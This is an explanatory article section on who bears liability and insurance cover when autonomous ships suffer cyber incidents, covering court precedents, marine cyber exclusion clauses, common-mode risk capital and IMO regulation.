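**Cargo.** The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen. Its passage plan didn't warn that depths outside the channel were unreliable. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the defective plan made the ship unseaworthy, so the cargo owners didn't have to contribute to the salvage costs. It also held that the shipowner was responsible even though the ship's officers had prepared the plan. A shipping line would probably also be responsible for a defective plan prepared by an AI agent.

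However, the precedent concerns a plan at the start of a voyage, while the false port notice changed the route when the ship was at sea. At that stage, an old exemption for navigational errors by the carrier's employees may protect the line. Courts would have to decide whether it also covers errors by software.

The shipping line could try to recover its loss from the software company, but contracts often cap such claims, sometimes at the price of the software. A new EU product liability law will cover software that enters the market after 9 December 2026. It will let an injured seafarer claim against the manufacturer, including for harm from missing security updates, but won't let the line claim for its ship. According to IMO, one government raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships in May. That would make it easier for victims to get compensation, but wouldn't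 by itself settle how the owner and the software supplier share the cost.

### What does the insurance cover?

In the University of Southampton policy brief *Navigating Cyber Risks on Autonomous Ships*, Ozcan (2025) concludes that current insurance policies leave autonomous ships mostly uninsured against cyber risks. Marine policies cover traditional dangers such as storms, fire and piracy, and their wording predates cyberattacks. Some may cover a cyber incident only because the wording doesn't exclude it, which insurers call silent cyber. Three standard clauses are meant to remove this uncertainty.

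| Clause | Loss from a computer used to inflict harm | Loss from a computer fault without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CL 380 | Excluded | Not excluded by this clause |
| LMA 5402 | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5403 | Excluded | Covered if the rest of the policy covers it |

Under LMA 5403, the line would be covered if a programmer's careless mistake in an update put the ship on the reef, but not if an attacker had altered the update. "Predominantly uninsured" is therefore fair for deliberate attacks under these clauses but too broad for accidents. Ozcan analysed policies and court cases, not claims, so the brief can't show how many owners have bought extra cyber cover.

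Spoofing is a particularly difficult case for the insurance clauses CL 380 and LMA 5403, which exclude losses from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". Suppose an army sends false GNSS signals to divert enemy drones, and a passing container ship runs aground. The owner could argue that nobody meant to harm the ship. The insurer could reply that the army meant to harm somebody, and that the clause requires only that. Ozcan notes that courts haven't tested the clauses extensively.

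It will often be unclear what happened. Under English law, the owner has to show that a danger named in the policy probably caused the loss, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. In 1985 the House of Lords rejected the claim for the *Popi M*, which had sunk in calm water, because its owners hadn't shown what probably sank it. A grounding is usually easier to bring within a policy than an unexplained sinking. The insurer would then have to prove that an attack caused the grounding, which is difficult, as *MSC Antonia* shows.

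Better logs would help investigators find the cause of an accident, but the owner and the supplier may have little reason to want them. An owner whose policy includes LMA 5403 loses cover if investigators find an intruder, but keeps it if the cause looks like an ordinary fault. The supplier holds much of the evidence and may also face a claim. If a ship installed a poisoned update three months before the accident, logs kept only for the MASS Code's minimum of 30 days might not show it. Insurers could make longer storage on an independent server a condition of cover.

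Ozcan proposes either adding cyber risks to existing marine policies or creating separate policies for autonomous ships. The first option would be cheaper and cover physical and digital losses together, but could leave the link between them unclear. Separate policies could be more precise, but insurers have little past data to price them.

### Twenty claims at once

A common-mode failure is harder to insure than the same average loss spread over many years. Suppose one insurer covers all 20 feeder ships, each worth $50 million, and any compromise destroys the ship. If each ship has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year, whether the risks are independent or come from one shared component.

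EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so the chance of losses exceeding that capital in any year can be at most 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing more than two ships in a year is about 0.1%, so $100 million, enough to cover two ships, is sufficient. With the shared component, there is a 1% chance of losing all 20, so the insurer needs $1 billion. It has to hold ten times as much capital for the same expected loss, and will charge more for that or refuse the business.

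Few security compromises would destroy a ship, and insurers spread their risk over many customers. This protects an insurer less if its customers use the same software. An insurer with ten small shipping lines may treat them as ten separate risks even though one supplier's update could affect them all. It should ask each customer for its software component lists and compare them before setting a price.

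The policy's wording also affects how much the insurer pays after such a failure. If one update causes ships to run aground in three countries over two weeks, the insurer and the line may disagree about whether this is one event or several. With a deductible (the part the customer pays) of $500,000 per event, the line would pay $10 million in deductibles for 20 separate events. But if the policy caps the insurer's payment for each event, counting 20 events would help the line by raising the maximum it could recover.

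### Flexible goals or enforceable detail?

Ships differ too much for one set of technical instructions. A fallback that suits a small research vessel may endanger a loaded feeder ship. Detailed rules also become outdated. If the IMO had required a particular digital signature ten years ago, ships might now have to keep a method that quantum computers threaten. Governments told the IMO in May that the code shouldn't create unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing.

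When a rule sets a goal, somebody has to judge whether a design meets it, but IMO records that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. A government with few specialists can check for a second source of position data much more easily than it can judge whether a ship's navigation is "robust". Owners can also choose where to register their ships, so a vague goal gives them a reason to pick a country whose officials interpret it leniently. Ozcan criticises the existing cyber guidelines for having no enforceable measures and for not addressing the specific needs of autonomous ships.

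E26 and E27 show that detailed rules can work when a requirement is stable and inspectors can test it. A few other requirements seem ready to be written in detail: a position check that doesn't depend on satellites, a cut-off for a compromised remote operations centre, a trial of each major update on one ship, and a yearly recovery drill. None of these would require a company to buy a particular AI model or sensor. Rules that set goals are better for things nobody yet knows how to test well, such as whether a vision model understands an unfamiliar warning sign.

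The IMO has begun work on a separate Maritime Cyber Code, but it is unlikely to supply this detail. DNV's *IMO’s Facilitation Committee (FAL 50)* describes the code as goal-based and non-mandatory, with completion planned for 2028. Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from FAL 50* adds that it should be flexible for governments. The mandatory cyber security measures that the IMO has approved concern maritime single windows, the government websites where ships file their port documents. Classification societies and insurers can act sooner on ships themselves, because they can add a tested requirement to a certificate or policy without waiting for a treaty.
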